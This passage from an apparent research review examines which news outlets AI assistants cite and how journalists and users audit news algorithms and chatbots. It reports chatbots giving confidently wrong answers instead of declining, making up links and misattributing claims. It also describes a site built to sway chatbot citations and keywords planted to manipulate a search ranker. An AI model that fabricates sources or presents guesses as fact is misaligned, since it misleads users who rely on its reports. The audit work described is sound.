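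The results are more consistent when web traffic is the baseline. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared the concentration of citations and traffic using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. This index adds up the squares of all the outlets' percentage shares, so it reaches 10,000 when one outlet has everything. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five AI systems in the main dataset, with the index for citations ranging from 1.23 times the index for traffic for Grok to 2.08 times for Gemini. Carragher acknowledges that some of this may be unavoidable because assistants cite so few sources.

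| Study | What it counted | Baseline | Result for assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minici and colleagues | Results for 24 news topics over a week | Google News | Fewer outlets, significantly so for two of three |
| Zhang and colleagues | All websites cited for 55,936 varied queries | Google and Bing, first page | Fewer links per answer, but a more even spread overall |
| *Web search in Latin America* | News outlets for 1,901 events | Google, Bing and Yahoo | Narrower in English, mixed in local languages |
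| Carragher | Citations of news outlets, by country | Web traffic | More concentrated |

The evidence therefore suggests that an assistant asked one question about the news in English will usually draw on a narrower range of outlets, but not that assistants cite a narrower range of websites in general.

Some companies' AI models cite a narrower range of news outlets than others. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* examines 366,087 citations from conversations that real users had with 12 models between March and May 2025. News outlets received 9 percent of the citations. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3 percent of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9 percent of Google's and 28.5 percent of Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8 percent of OpenAI's news citations.

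The Gini index ranks the companies differently, with Perplexity's citations spread less evenly across outlets (0.77) than Google's (0.69). Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets, compared with Google's 881, but cited many of them only once or twice. These rarely cited outlets made Perplexity's sources more varied but also raised its Gini index.

Right-leaning outlets received between 0.3 and 1.2 percent of each company's news citations. This doesn't contradict Minici and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o-mini was to the right of Google News, because the citation study didn't compare the assistants with a search engine. It also rated outlets by their audience and defined the centre broadly enough to include CNN and the New York Times. Most citations from all three companies went to centre outlets.

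Users in that study compared pairs of answers and picked the better one. Across 1,534 comparisons, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news sources significantly affected their choice. Companies are therefore unlikely to learn about missing outlets from user ratings.

### Local and national outlets

*Web search in Latin America* provides the clearest evidence about places. The researchers took events from April and May 2025 in nine countries and wrote a question about each. They varied the question's language and the user's location separately, which produced four kinds of user: locals, tourists searching in English, emigrants searching from the United States in their own language, and foreigners.

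Locals were the only group that got less domestic news from every assistant than from the search engines. The search engines gave them domestic outlets 41.3 percent of the time, and the assistants' share was 3.6 (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.6 (Perplexity) percentage points lower. But Google gave less domestic news than Bing or Yahoo, and the difference between GPT-4o-mini and Google alone was not statistically significant.

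For Claude, Grok and Perplexity, the researchers counted every page that the search returned, whether or not the answer cited it. The domestic outlets were therefore already missing from the search results before the model wrote anything. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers could see only the citations, so they could not tell at which step domestic outlets dropped out.

The supply of local websites explains part of the pattern. Countries with more registered web domains generally had a higher share of domestic news. Only Brazil and Argentina had more than 50 percent domestic news in every system. But the supply of websites cannot explain why assistants returned less domestic news than search engines about the same events. Companies have since replaced the four models, which were small or early, so the size of the gap may have changed.

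An Australian study is harder to interpret. *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (University of Sydney, 2026) presents Timothy Koskie's finding that Microsoft's Copilot systematically favoured international outlets over Australian ones. Koskie's 2024 research examined 434 news summaries, according to *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (Birmingham, 2026). Only about one in five responses linked to Australian media.

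Koskie used seven prompts that Copilot had suggested. One of them asked for "the top global news stories today", according to ACS's *How AI is reshaping Australian news*. There is no particular reason to expect an Australian outlet in the answer to that prompt. A fairer test would ask Copilot about Australian events and put the same questions to a search engine.

Cyber Daily's *Nine, Microsoft partner for AI use in news* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since signed an agreement with Nine Entertainment, which publishes The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age. The July 2026 agreement lets Copilot use Nine's articles beyond the previews that non-subscribers see. If Nine's share of Copilot's citations has risen since July, this would suggest that paywalls caused some of the earlier shortage.

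### Hindi and other languages

Suzgun and colleagues tested whether chatbots could find specific facts in the day's news. From February 9 to 22, 2026, they collected articles from the BBC's English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. Each day, a language model turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, for a total of 2,100 over the two weeks. The researchers then put the questions to six chatbots with web search.

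The six chatbots were right 79 percent of the time in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in each of the other languages. All six did worst in Hindi. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 percentage points of English, so the lower accuracy doesn't seem to extend to non-English languages in general.

For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any single Hindi news outlet. The lead was small, at 3.1 percent of citations against 2.2 percent for the Hindi outlet Aaj Tak, and Hindi outlets together may well have received more than Wikipedia. The list of most-cited Indian news sites is more telling, because two of the top three, Hindustan Times and India Today, publish mainly in English.

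Most errors began with the search. Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors across all languages by cause:

| Cause of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| The search found a page on the right subject with different details | 32.7% |
| The chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| The chatbot misread the correct page | 3.3% |
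| Other causes | 17.0% |

These shares are approximate because all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5 percent of the errors. But tests of the chatbots without web search support the same conclusion. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points on the North American questions but by as little as 15 points in Hindi, so searching the web had helped much less in Hindi. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, which also suggests that their main weakness was in finding Hindi articles.

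Two features of the test may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have brought back more English pages than a user in India would get. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, and the chatbots did worse on these topics in every language. The difference in topics explains only part of the gap, since accuracy was still lower in Hindi within education, for example. Many of the Hindi failures involved village-level incidents and details of local administration, so users probably miss local stories more often than national ones.

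The absolute scores also overstate the assistants' accuracy. On one later day, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without answer options, and accuracy was 87 percent with the options and about 70 percent without them. The BBC is also a prominent source that search engines index well, and facts that appear only in a small regional paper would probably be harder to find.

Languages with less material online may fare worse than Hindi. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that ChatGPT cited an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. A third of its Twi answers cited no sources. This shortage was not inevitable, since Perplexity cited between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in all seven languages.

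In the same audit, the share of local sources depended heavily on how "local" was defined. Only 2.5 percent of the citations for Twi went to Ghanaian web domains, but the share rose to 37.6 percent when the researchers also counted pages written in Twi on other domains. A news auditor who identified local outlets by their web addresses could also misclassify some, because many national newspapers use addresses that end in ".com".

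The language of a question can also affect how often AI assistants cite state media. Carragher looked at citations of a country's own outlets by AI systems answering users in that country. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 percent of these citations when users wrote in the national language and 6.0 percent when they wrote in English. The imbalance in the national language came from too few citations of commercial outlets, which got only 61 percent of the share their web traffic would predict. State outlets of the same size got about their predicted share.

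This finding is based on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Russia and China account for most of the difference. When Carragher gave each country equal weight, the preference for state media was not statistically significant. The finding is a good reason to audit answers in Russian and Chinese, but it is weak evidence about other languages.

### Outlets that block assistants, and outlets that license to them

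Some outlets are missing from AI answers because they chose to be. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools (IPPR, *Revealed*, 2026). ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most popular news source. Perplexity cited it in 36 percent of answers, and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited it in 52.5 percent.

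The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News that opt out (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*). The opt-out therefore excluded the BBC before ChatGPT could select any of its articles. Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that the BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawlers, but Perplexity still cites it widely.

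An assistant can leave out an outlet and still report most of its facts. Suzgun and colleagues asked assistants questions that were all drawn from BBC articles. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers. Claude never cited it but still answered 90.4 percent of the questions correctly, because it found most of the facts on other sites. An audit of outlets would record this as a total omission, even though an audit of facts would find that Claude missed little.

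Licensing may have the opposite effect. The Guardian has an agreement with OpenAI, and ChatGPT cited it in 58 percent of answers in the British test, far more than any other outlet. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets that had partnerships with OpenAI and found that GPT-4o-mini ranked them higher and gave them a larger share of its results than the other systems did.

OpenAI might deliberately promote its partners, or its assistant might use them more because it can read their articles in full. An experiment with a fixed pool of candidate pages could distinguish between these explanations. The Guardian announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, but that May the assistants in Minici and colleagues' audit still showed it less than Google News did. Google's Gemini also cited it in 53 percent of answers in the British test, so the partnership cannot be the only reason for its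 prominence.

### AI-generated pages among the citations

When assistants cannot use a news outlet's articles, they may use other pages instead, including pages written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They retrieved the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages the assistants cited and ran it through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated writing.

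Pangram judged about 16 percent of these pages to be AI-generated. The share was 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. In a preliminary test, Pangram mislabelled none of 200 human-written texts. By the 3/n rule, its true false-positive rate on such texts is probably below 1.5 percent, so false positives would account for fewer than 300 of the 3,056 pages it flagged.

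Pangram missed far more than it wrongly flagged. It failed to detect 31 percent of 105 articles from websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat the 16 percent of pages that Pangram flagged as a lower bound. That holds for the pages they could copy, but the calculation leaves out the 27 percent of cited pages that they couldn't. If people wrote all of those, Pangram's flagged share of all cited pages would be about 12 percent.

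Few of the 25 most-cited websites were news outlets. Government sites received a third of the citations to those 25, and Wikipedia received 15 percent. But many of the questions didn't call for news. One asked who the first US president was, and others asked about medicines. The audit also didn't compare the assistants with an ordinary search engine, so it doesn't show that they cite more AI-generated pages than Google lists.

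It also doesn't show that these AI-generated pages replaced journalism. Replacement is plausible, because research cited by Allaham and Diakopoulos found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation do. An auditor could test this by asking assistants about stories that only outlets blocking AI crawlers reported in detail, and about stories that open outlets also covered, then checking whether the assistants cite more AI-generated pages for the first group.

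## How do journalists test news platforms and chatbots for publication?

Journalists usually begin an audit because something looks odd. In 2019 Matt Tracy, a reporter at Gay City News, noticed that Google News often seemed to promote homophobic and transphobic articles. Tracy studied its recommendations for five days and reported that it prioritized fringe anti-gay websites. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *How to conduct a DIY algorithm audit*, a 2024 guide by Andy Lee Roth and avram anderson, uses Tracy's story as its example. The guide breaks an audit into six steps that a reporter can carry out without programming.

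### The six steps

Reporters first choose a focus narrow enough to measure, such as a difference between groups of people or kinds of content, and define a normal result as the baseline. Next, they decide when to start and stop collecting results and how often to check. They then set up the browser so that their own history and location don't shape the results, for example by logging out and clearing cookies, and choose search terms that ordinary people would use. They save every result with its search term, date and position. Finally, they sort the results into categories and compare them with the baseline.

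Roth and anderson have found that someone working alone can collect enough data in a week. That is plausible for an obvious pattern, but a week is too short to show that a small outlet is missing. A reporter who saved 20 different results a day would have 140 after a week, and by the 3/n rule, an outlet that appeared in none of them could still have a true share of 2 percent.

The guide's advice on search terms has a bigger weakness. It suggests trying out terms and adjusting them, because small changes can bring up stereotypes or other harmful content. A reporter who adjusts the terms until harmful content appears has shown that the system can produce it, but not how often it does. To measure how often, the reporter should finalize the list of terms before collecting data and then publish the whole list.

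Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a reporter also has to ask it more than once. The guide's six steps don't include getting the company's reply. It recommends interviewing developers and affected people to supplement a finished audit.

### The Wall Street Journal's TikTok accounts

In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal published one of the best-known newsroom audits, a sock-puppet study of TikTok. Its journalists built hundreds of automated accounts and programmed each to linger on certain videos, such as those about thinness. TikTok quickly showed the accounts many more videos of the same kind. One account, programmed to focus on sadness and depression, was getting a stream of depressing videos within half an hour.

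Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and did not find this "rabbit hole" effect, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). Neither result refutes the other, because a recommender responds to each user's past activity and to what other users are doing, so nobody can run exactly the same test twice. At about the same time, Der Spiegel revealed internal TikTok documents, according to which the main feed held back some videos that would have interested users.

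The Journal's design was good at isolating one signal, the time spent on a video, but less good at predicting what happens to people. A person who got tired of sad videos and scrolled past the next ten would send TikTok a different signal. The test couldn't capture that change because its accounts followed fixed instructions.

A platform can run a much stronger test on its real users. In 2021 Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users, which found that its timeline algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six of seven countries. But as AlgorithmWatch points out, few platforms are credible enough for outsiders to trust their studies of themselves.

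### Counting wrong answers

Since 2025 newsrooms have mostly tested chatbots. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center at Columbia University. The researchers picked ten random articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They ran 1,600 queries in all.

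When the tools couldn't answer a question, they generally gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copies of an article on other sites. A licensing deal with a publisher did not guarantee correct citations. Several tools seemed to ignore publishers' instructions to keep their crawlers out.

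The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. The task was therefore easy, which makes the tools' failures look worse. But because this selection guaranteed that Google would succeed, the test doesn't measure how much worse the tools are than Google at finding news in general. It also measures attribution more than omission, since a tool that links to a copy still gives the reader the story and omits only the original outlet.

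The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a broader test later that year. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary news questions, such as whether Trump can run for a third term. Journalists then graded about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them, according to DW (2025), which took part in the test.

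MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 45 percent of answers had a significant problem. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems in 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent contained made-up or outdated details. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. If the four assistants gave about equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent, so Gemini raised the overall figure by about 10 percentage points.

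Hiding the assistants' names does more to prevent bias in the ranking of the four than in the 45 percent figure, because a journalist who distrusted AI in general could still have graded all of them harshly. The broadcasters could have checked for this by mixing in some answers written by people.

The study followed a smaller one that the BBC published in February 2025, which found significant problems in more than half of the assistants' answers. The EBU reports that the assistants have improved since then, but warns against comparing the two results directly because the second study involved many publishers. The EBU said in 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, it still cited the October 2025 figures when it called for enforceable rules on AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that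 protect public service media* (2026). The companies have replaced their models since the study, so the 45 percent figure describes earlier models.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by the American public broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic monastery there, so one leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR collected results from four search engines.

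The chatbots debunked the false story about three quarters of the time on average. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard when asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally. It attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

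To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. A page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo put above their results failed more often.

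The rule favoured search engines, because a page with nine misleading links and one good one would pass. A page with no relevant links would also pass, so a search engine could avoid failure by omitting the subject. The chatbots still did better, which is good evidence in their favour, at least for English questions about known falsehoods. The results for individual products are less certain, because each chatbot answered only 30 questions, two for each of the 15 false stories. A chatbot that debunked the falsehood in 75 percent of its answers could have a true rate from about 57 to 87 percent, even if the paired questions are treated as independent. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

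Election tests have found more basic mistakes. After the Scottish election in May 2026, Werdmuller's *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* described a test in which 44.4 percent of AI answers to 75 questions about the ballot were at least partly wrong. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in the United States, in which chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48 percent of the time.

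### Counting poor sources

An accurate answer can still rely on a source that hides its purpose. In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published a test in Politico that measured how often chatbots cite partisan websites posing as local news. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and collected 168 answers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 percent of the answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

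The share of answers that cited a partisan site ranged from 70.8 percent for ChatGPT to 29.2 percent for Grok. If each chatbot answered 24 questions, that is 17 answers for ChatGPT, 13 each for Copilot and Perplexity, and 7 for Grok. The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot could easily be due to chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Grok probably isn't.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles as the right-leaning ones, the chatbots would have shown no preference for either side.

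The 48.2 percent rate is probably higher than it would be for election questions in general, because the test questions concerned particular sites, and most election questions may be about subjects that no such site has covered. A voter in a close race, where these sites concentrate, might still encounter them about that often.

NPR found a similar rate for ChatGPT in October, using different sites. The security firm VisionHeight had identified a network of 37 websites that mostly promoted Democrats. Ten of them presented themselves as local news outlets, each promoting one candidate for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. All the sites had been online only since September 15, and they explicitly allowed AI crawlers.

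On October 22 and 23, NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network of such sites in 19 answers. Gemini declined to answer seven questions and did not cite the network in the other 30. By the 3/n rule, those 30 answers show only that Gemini would cite the network for fewer than about 10 percent of such questions.

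Google's first page of results did not include the sites either, but a reporter who ran the same test three weeks earlier could have reached a different conclusion about Google. In early October, VisionHeight had found at least one of the sites on Google's first page, above the established election guide Ballotpedia. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it.

The Washington Post found even faster changes when it tested how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man had built with AI to influence their answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the Post's finding that ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers and Copilot in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides, but in the Post's second round it began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently.

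A citation does not show that a chatbot's answer endorses the source. In March 2026 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict NPR's finding that chatbots usually debunk such propaganda, because a chatbot can cite a state outlet to refute it. When NPR and NewsGuard asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. If it had linked to one of those reports, a count of sources would have classed the answer as a failure, even though NPR considered it a success.

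These tests also don't examine what the chatbots could have cited instead. NPR's count shows that chatbots cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, but not whether they omitted real reporting from Kalamazoo. To find out, a reporter would need a list of what genuine local outlets had published about each race.

### Looking for missing sources

The largest test of local news came from Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI search. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, on subjects such as crime, planning, roads and council decisions. That makes 10,000 prompts, but Searchable counts 30,000, so it presumably asked each question three times. Waugh (2026) reported the results in the Press Gazette article *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*.

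Press Gazette reports that ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3 percent of questions and local news sources for 0.9 percent. It also reports that on local queries ChatGPT cited local newspapers 21.2 percent of the time and national ones 18.8 percent. The two figures for local news can't be shares of the same total. The 0.9 percent appears in a comparison with council updates, so it may cover only some of the questions, or only the main source of each answer. It is safer to say only that ChatGPT relied far more on official sources than on local journalism, without giving a ratio.

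Searchable also listed the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most, and only one was a local title, Wales Online in 18th place. This is weak evidence that ChatGPT neglects local outlets, because a newspaper that covers one of the 100 towns can appear in answers to only about 1 percent of the questions. It would rarely make the list even if ChatGPT cited it in all of those answers. Fischer and colleagues created the same problem when they pooled every US county in their audit of Google News. A better measure would be the share of towns for which ChatGPT cited at least one of the town's own outlets.

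Official sources are sometimes the right choice. Police websites appeared in 95.9 percent of the answers about crime, and the police are probably the right source for burglary figures, but someone who wants to know whether they handled a case badly needs other sources too. Searchable could separate these two kinds of questions by having local editors mark in advance which ones call for independent reporting.

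The newspapers may also have blocked ChatGPT. In *KI-søket finner kommunens meldinger, men ikke lokalavisens*, Sadana (2026) checked 24 local and regional newspapers in Norway and found that 22 blocked the crawler ChatGPT uses for search, while council websites nearly always allowed it. If British papers do the same, an assistant could favour councils even if it has no preference for official sources. Searchable could test this by comparing towns whose papers block the crawler with towns whose papers allow it.

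Small tests can find the same kind of gap. When ChatGPT's search feature was new, a journalist writing for Poynter (2024) asked it what was happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. It returned articles from the New York Post, The Sun and People, along with real estate blogs, but nothing from Florida's largest newspapers. Three cities are too few to estimate how often such omissions occur, but the test showed that the problem existed, and anyone could repeat it in a few minutes.

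### Why the percentages can't be compared

Several of these tests produced figures close to one half, which makes it tempting to treat them as confirming each other. They measured different things:

| Test | Result | Out of | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 45% | About 3,000 answers to news questions | Any significant problem |
| Scottish election, May 2026 | 44.4% | AI answers to 75 questions | Answers at least partly wrong |
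| US voter guides, November 2026 | Up to 48% | 3,000 guides | Basic information wrong, at the highest rate found |
| NewsGuard, September 2026 | 48.2% | 168 election answers | At least one of a set of partisan sites cited |
| NPR, October 2026 | 19 of 37 | ChatGPT's answers on elections | Any site in one network cited |

A chatbot could do badly on one measure in the table and perfectly on another. For example, if it answered every election question correctly but always cited a partisan site, it would score 0 percent on the Scottish measure and 100 percent on NewsGuard's. A chatbot that cited only the Associated Press would do well on both, even though it omitted every local paper in the country.

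The results depend as much on the difficulty of the questions as on what the testers count. NPR and NewsGuard built their questions around deliberate falsehoods, the Tow Center chose excerpts that were easy to find, and the EBU used common questions about the news. None of them drew a random sample of the questions people ask, so none of the percentages gives the chance that a user's next answer will be wrong.

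Testers also disagree about whether to count a chatbot's refusal to answer as a failure. NewsGuard (2025) did so when it reported a 40 percent "fail rate" for 11 chatbots that June. Of the 330 answers, 94 (28 percent) contained false information and another 38 were non-responses. The Tow Center, by contrast, criticised chatbots for not declining often enough.

Counting refusals as failures can change an audit's headline. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a later NewsGuard audit, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, against 24 percent for Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects sensitive to Beijing. Such a refusal is a serious omission, but a reader who sees only the 53 percent will probably assume that the chatbots repeated the propaganda.

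### Who runs the tests, and what they gain

Many of the testers have a stake in the result. News publishers compete with AI assistants for readers, and some are in open dispute with the companies that make the assistants. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that publishers planned to charge AI companies for taking their content without permission and to sue those that did not pay. When the EBU (2025) announced its study, it also pressed regulators to enforce existing laws against AI companies. NPR was among the broadcasters that took part, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

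Other testers sell products meant to fix the problems they report. NewsGuard charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so a finding that chatbots cite disguised partisan sites without warning also promotes the extension. Searchable can likewise expect more business from publishers who learn that ChatGPT leaves them out of its answers.

These interests are a reason to check the methods, but not to dismiss the findings. In August, NPR and NewsGuard both stood to gain from a bad result for chatbots, yet they published a fairly good one. They also divided the work sensibly. NewsGuard chose the false stories and questioned the chatbots, while NPR graded the answers and published its grading rules.

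NewsGuard's choice of stories is harder to check. Its staff wrote in Lawfare that its monthly tests draw on a proprietary database of false claims, so outsiders can't tell whether the claims it tests are typical. The August stories may have been easier than average, because NewsGuard had published a fact-check of each one, and research cited by NPR suggests that chatbots do better when fact-checks exist and worse when reliable sources are scarce. A falsehood that no fact-checker has noticed would be a harder test, but a tester would have to find it first.

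Readers can judge a test for bias much more easily if the tester publishes every question, answer and citation, along with the dates and model names. Anyone could then regrade the answers, for example to separate refusals from falsehoods. Publishing these records doesn't prove that the questions were fair, but it lets critics propose different ones and rerun the test.

The company's reply is useful too, even when self-serving. Google told NPR that the August questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. That is a fair objection to claims about everyday answers, but these are the kinds of questions on which propaganda does its damage while a story is new. A reply can also reveal a cause the tester could not see. For example, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT leaves out BBC News because the BBC has opted out.

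Contacting the company can change what the reporter is testing. After NPR shared its failed Bing queries with Microsoft, those queries stopped producing AI summaries, and Google said it had already updated some answers. A reporter should finish collecting answers before asking for comment, then test again with the old questions and some new ones. If only the old ones improve, the company has probably corrected those answers without fixing the cause.

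During NPR's October test, OpenAI replied that it takes action to improve its models' responses when people bring issues to its attention. NPR then asked ChatGPT one of the questions five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time.

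## What can ordinary users find that expert auditors miss?

Researchers and reporters have to decide what to look for before they start an audit. Users can find problems that auditors didn't think to look for, because together they use a system in more ways than its developers or auditors could think of. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how users detect and investigate harmful system behaviour that they come across in normal use. It collects 15 cases, none of them about a news app, and examines four in depth.

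### A cropped picture on Twitter

In September 2020 a researcher named Colin Madland tweeted a wide screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague, whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter's automatic preview crop showed only Madland, who is white. Madland flipped the image so the two men changed sides, and Twitter cropped out the colleague again.

Other users joined in. One put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, users swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

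Shen and colleagues divide an everyday audit into four phases. Somebody notices a fault, tells others, and tests possible explanations with them. Ideally, the company then fixes the fault. Twitter said it had tested its image cropping for bias before using it. After the users' audit, it promised to rely less on machine learning and to give users more control.

Swapping the ties was a good test because it changed only one thing. But users chose which pictures to try, and people are more likely to share a shocking crop than an ordinary one, so the tests don't show how often the algorithm cropped out Black faces.

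Users had noticed another fault in the same algorithm 20 months earlier, when it cut off both women's heads in a preview of two men and two women. Hardly anyone joined their audit, and it had little effect. So a company can't infer from a lack of complaints that its system works well.

The amount of publicity a case gets doesn't show how strong the evidence is. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site turned this into a score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this by filling in the form, yet the case got little attention. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1.

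### Companies that ask users to audit

Some companies now organise such audits themselves. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. The practitioners had turned to users because software toolkits and tests by their own staff missed problems. Most held individual sessions or focus groups, and some paid crowdworkers to flag offensive sentences. Four had built reporting features into their products.

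Recruitment was difficult, and six practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or previous users to find participants. One American company with few Asian employees struggled to find people from Japan and Korea who could judge its labels for the sea between the two countries. A news app would have similar trouble finding readers in the places it covers worst, because those readers have the least reason to use it.

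One practitioner described a vicious cycle. The company's data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before they would approve a study with a new community, but the company had none because it had never treated those people as users.

Practitioners also disagreed about how much guidance to give users. Those given too little misunderstood the task or left out details the staff needed, but too much could lead users to look only for problems the staff already suspected.

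The reports were also hard to combine. In most crowdsourced work, a company can discard the answer of someone who disagrees with everybody else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognised the problem. If 40 readers check a news app's list and only one lives in the town whose council scandal is missing, a majority vote would discard the only useful report.

Six of the 12 practitioners interviewed said their companies feared bad publicity, and one recalled users who turned the worst outputs they could find into a social media story instead of reporting them. Eight expected companies to prioritize some users' complaints over others. All 12 worked in the United States and were enthusiastic about fairness, so resistance across the industry is probably stronger than these interviews suggest.

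### Why readers seldom notice a missing story

Madland could see that Twitter had cropped someone out because he had the original image. News readers see only the stories the system selects, and have no reason to look for one they have never heard of.

*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops at the University of Glasgow in which 21 people audited a search engine that the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia. When participants searched for "famous doctor", the more advanced of the engine's two ranking models returned mostly biographies. They soon remarked that most of the doctors were men and most were European. They spotted this kind of omission because they already knew that many doctors are women and many are not European.

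The participants did much worse in the last task, a search for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers had inserted the words "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" into the title and snippet of a biography of Helen Keaney. This raised the biography from 17th place into the top five. Although the list showed only five results and the participants knew they were there to audit it, they accepted the ranking until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely.

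Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust in a model that had done well earlier. That is plausible, but every group saw the planted result with the same model. To test the explanation, the researchers would need to show another group the planted result with the weaker model.

The planted biography also pushed another article out of the top five. A careful reader could have spotted Keaney's biography, but nothing on the screen pointed to the article it had displaced. One participant compared the problem to a pie chart, in which you can't tell whether 20 is a lot until you know what 100 looks like.

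Readers who notice something odd may blame themselves. Einarsson and colleagues had 24 readers of the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet use a test account for two weeks, then showed them recommendations based on what they had read. One faulty list contained only automatically generated articles about house prices. Some participants recognised the error, but others wondered whether they had clicked on something without realising, and one recalled that a neighbour had recently sold a house. Another reader, shown four housing stories, suspected the publisher was pushing them.

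A reader who thinks "I must have clicked on something" is unlikely to report a fault. The reader who suspected an agenda might have reported a fault but given the wrong cause. Publishers that rely on complaints would learn little from either reader.

### Knowing what should be there

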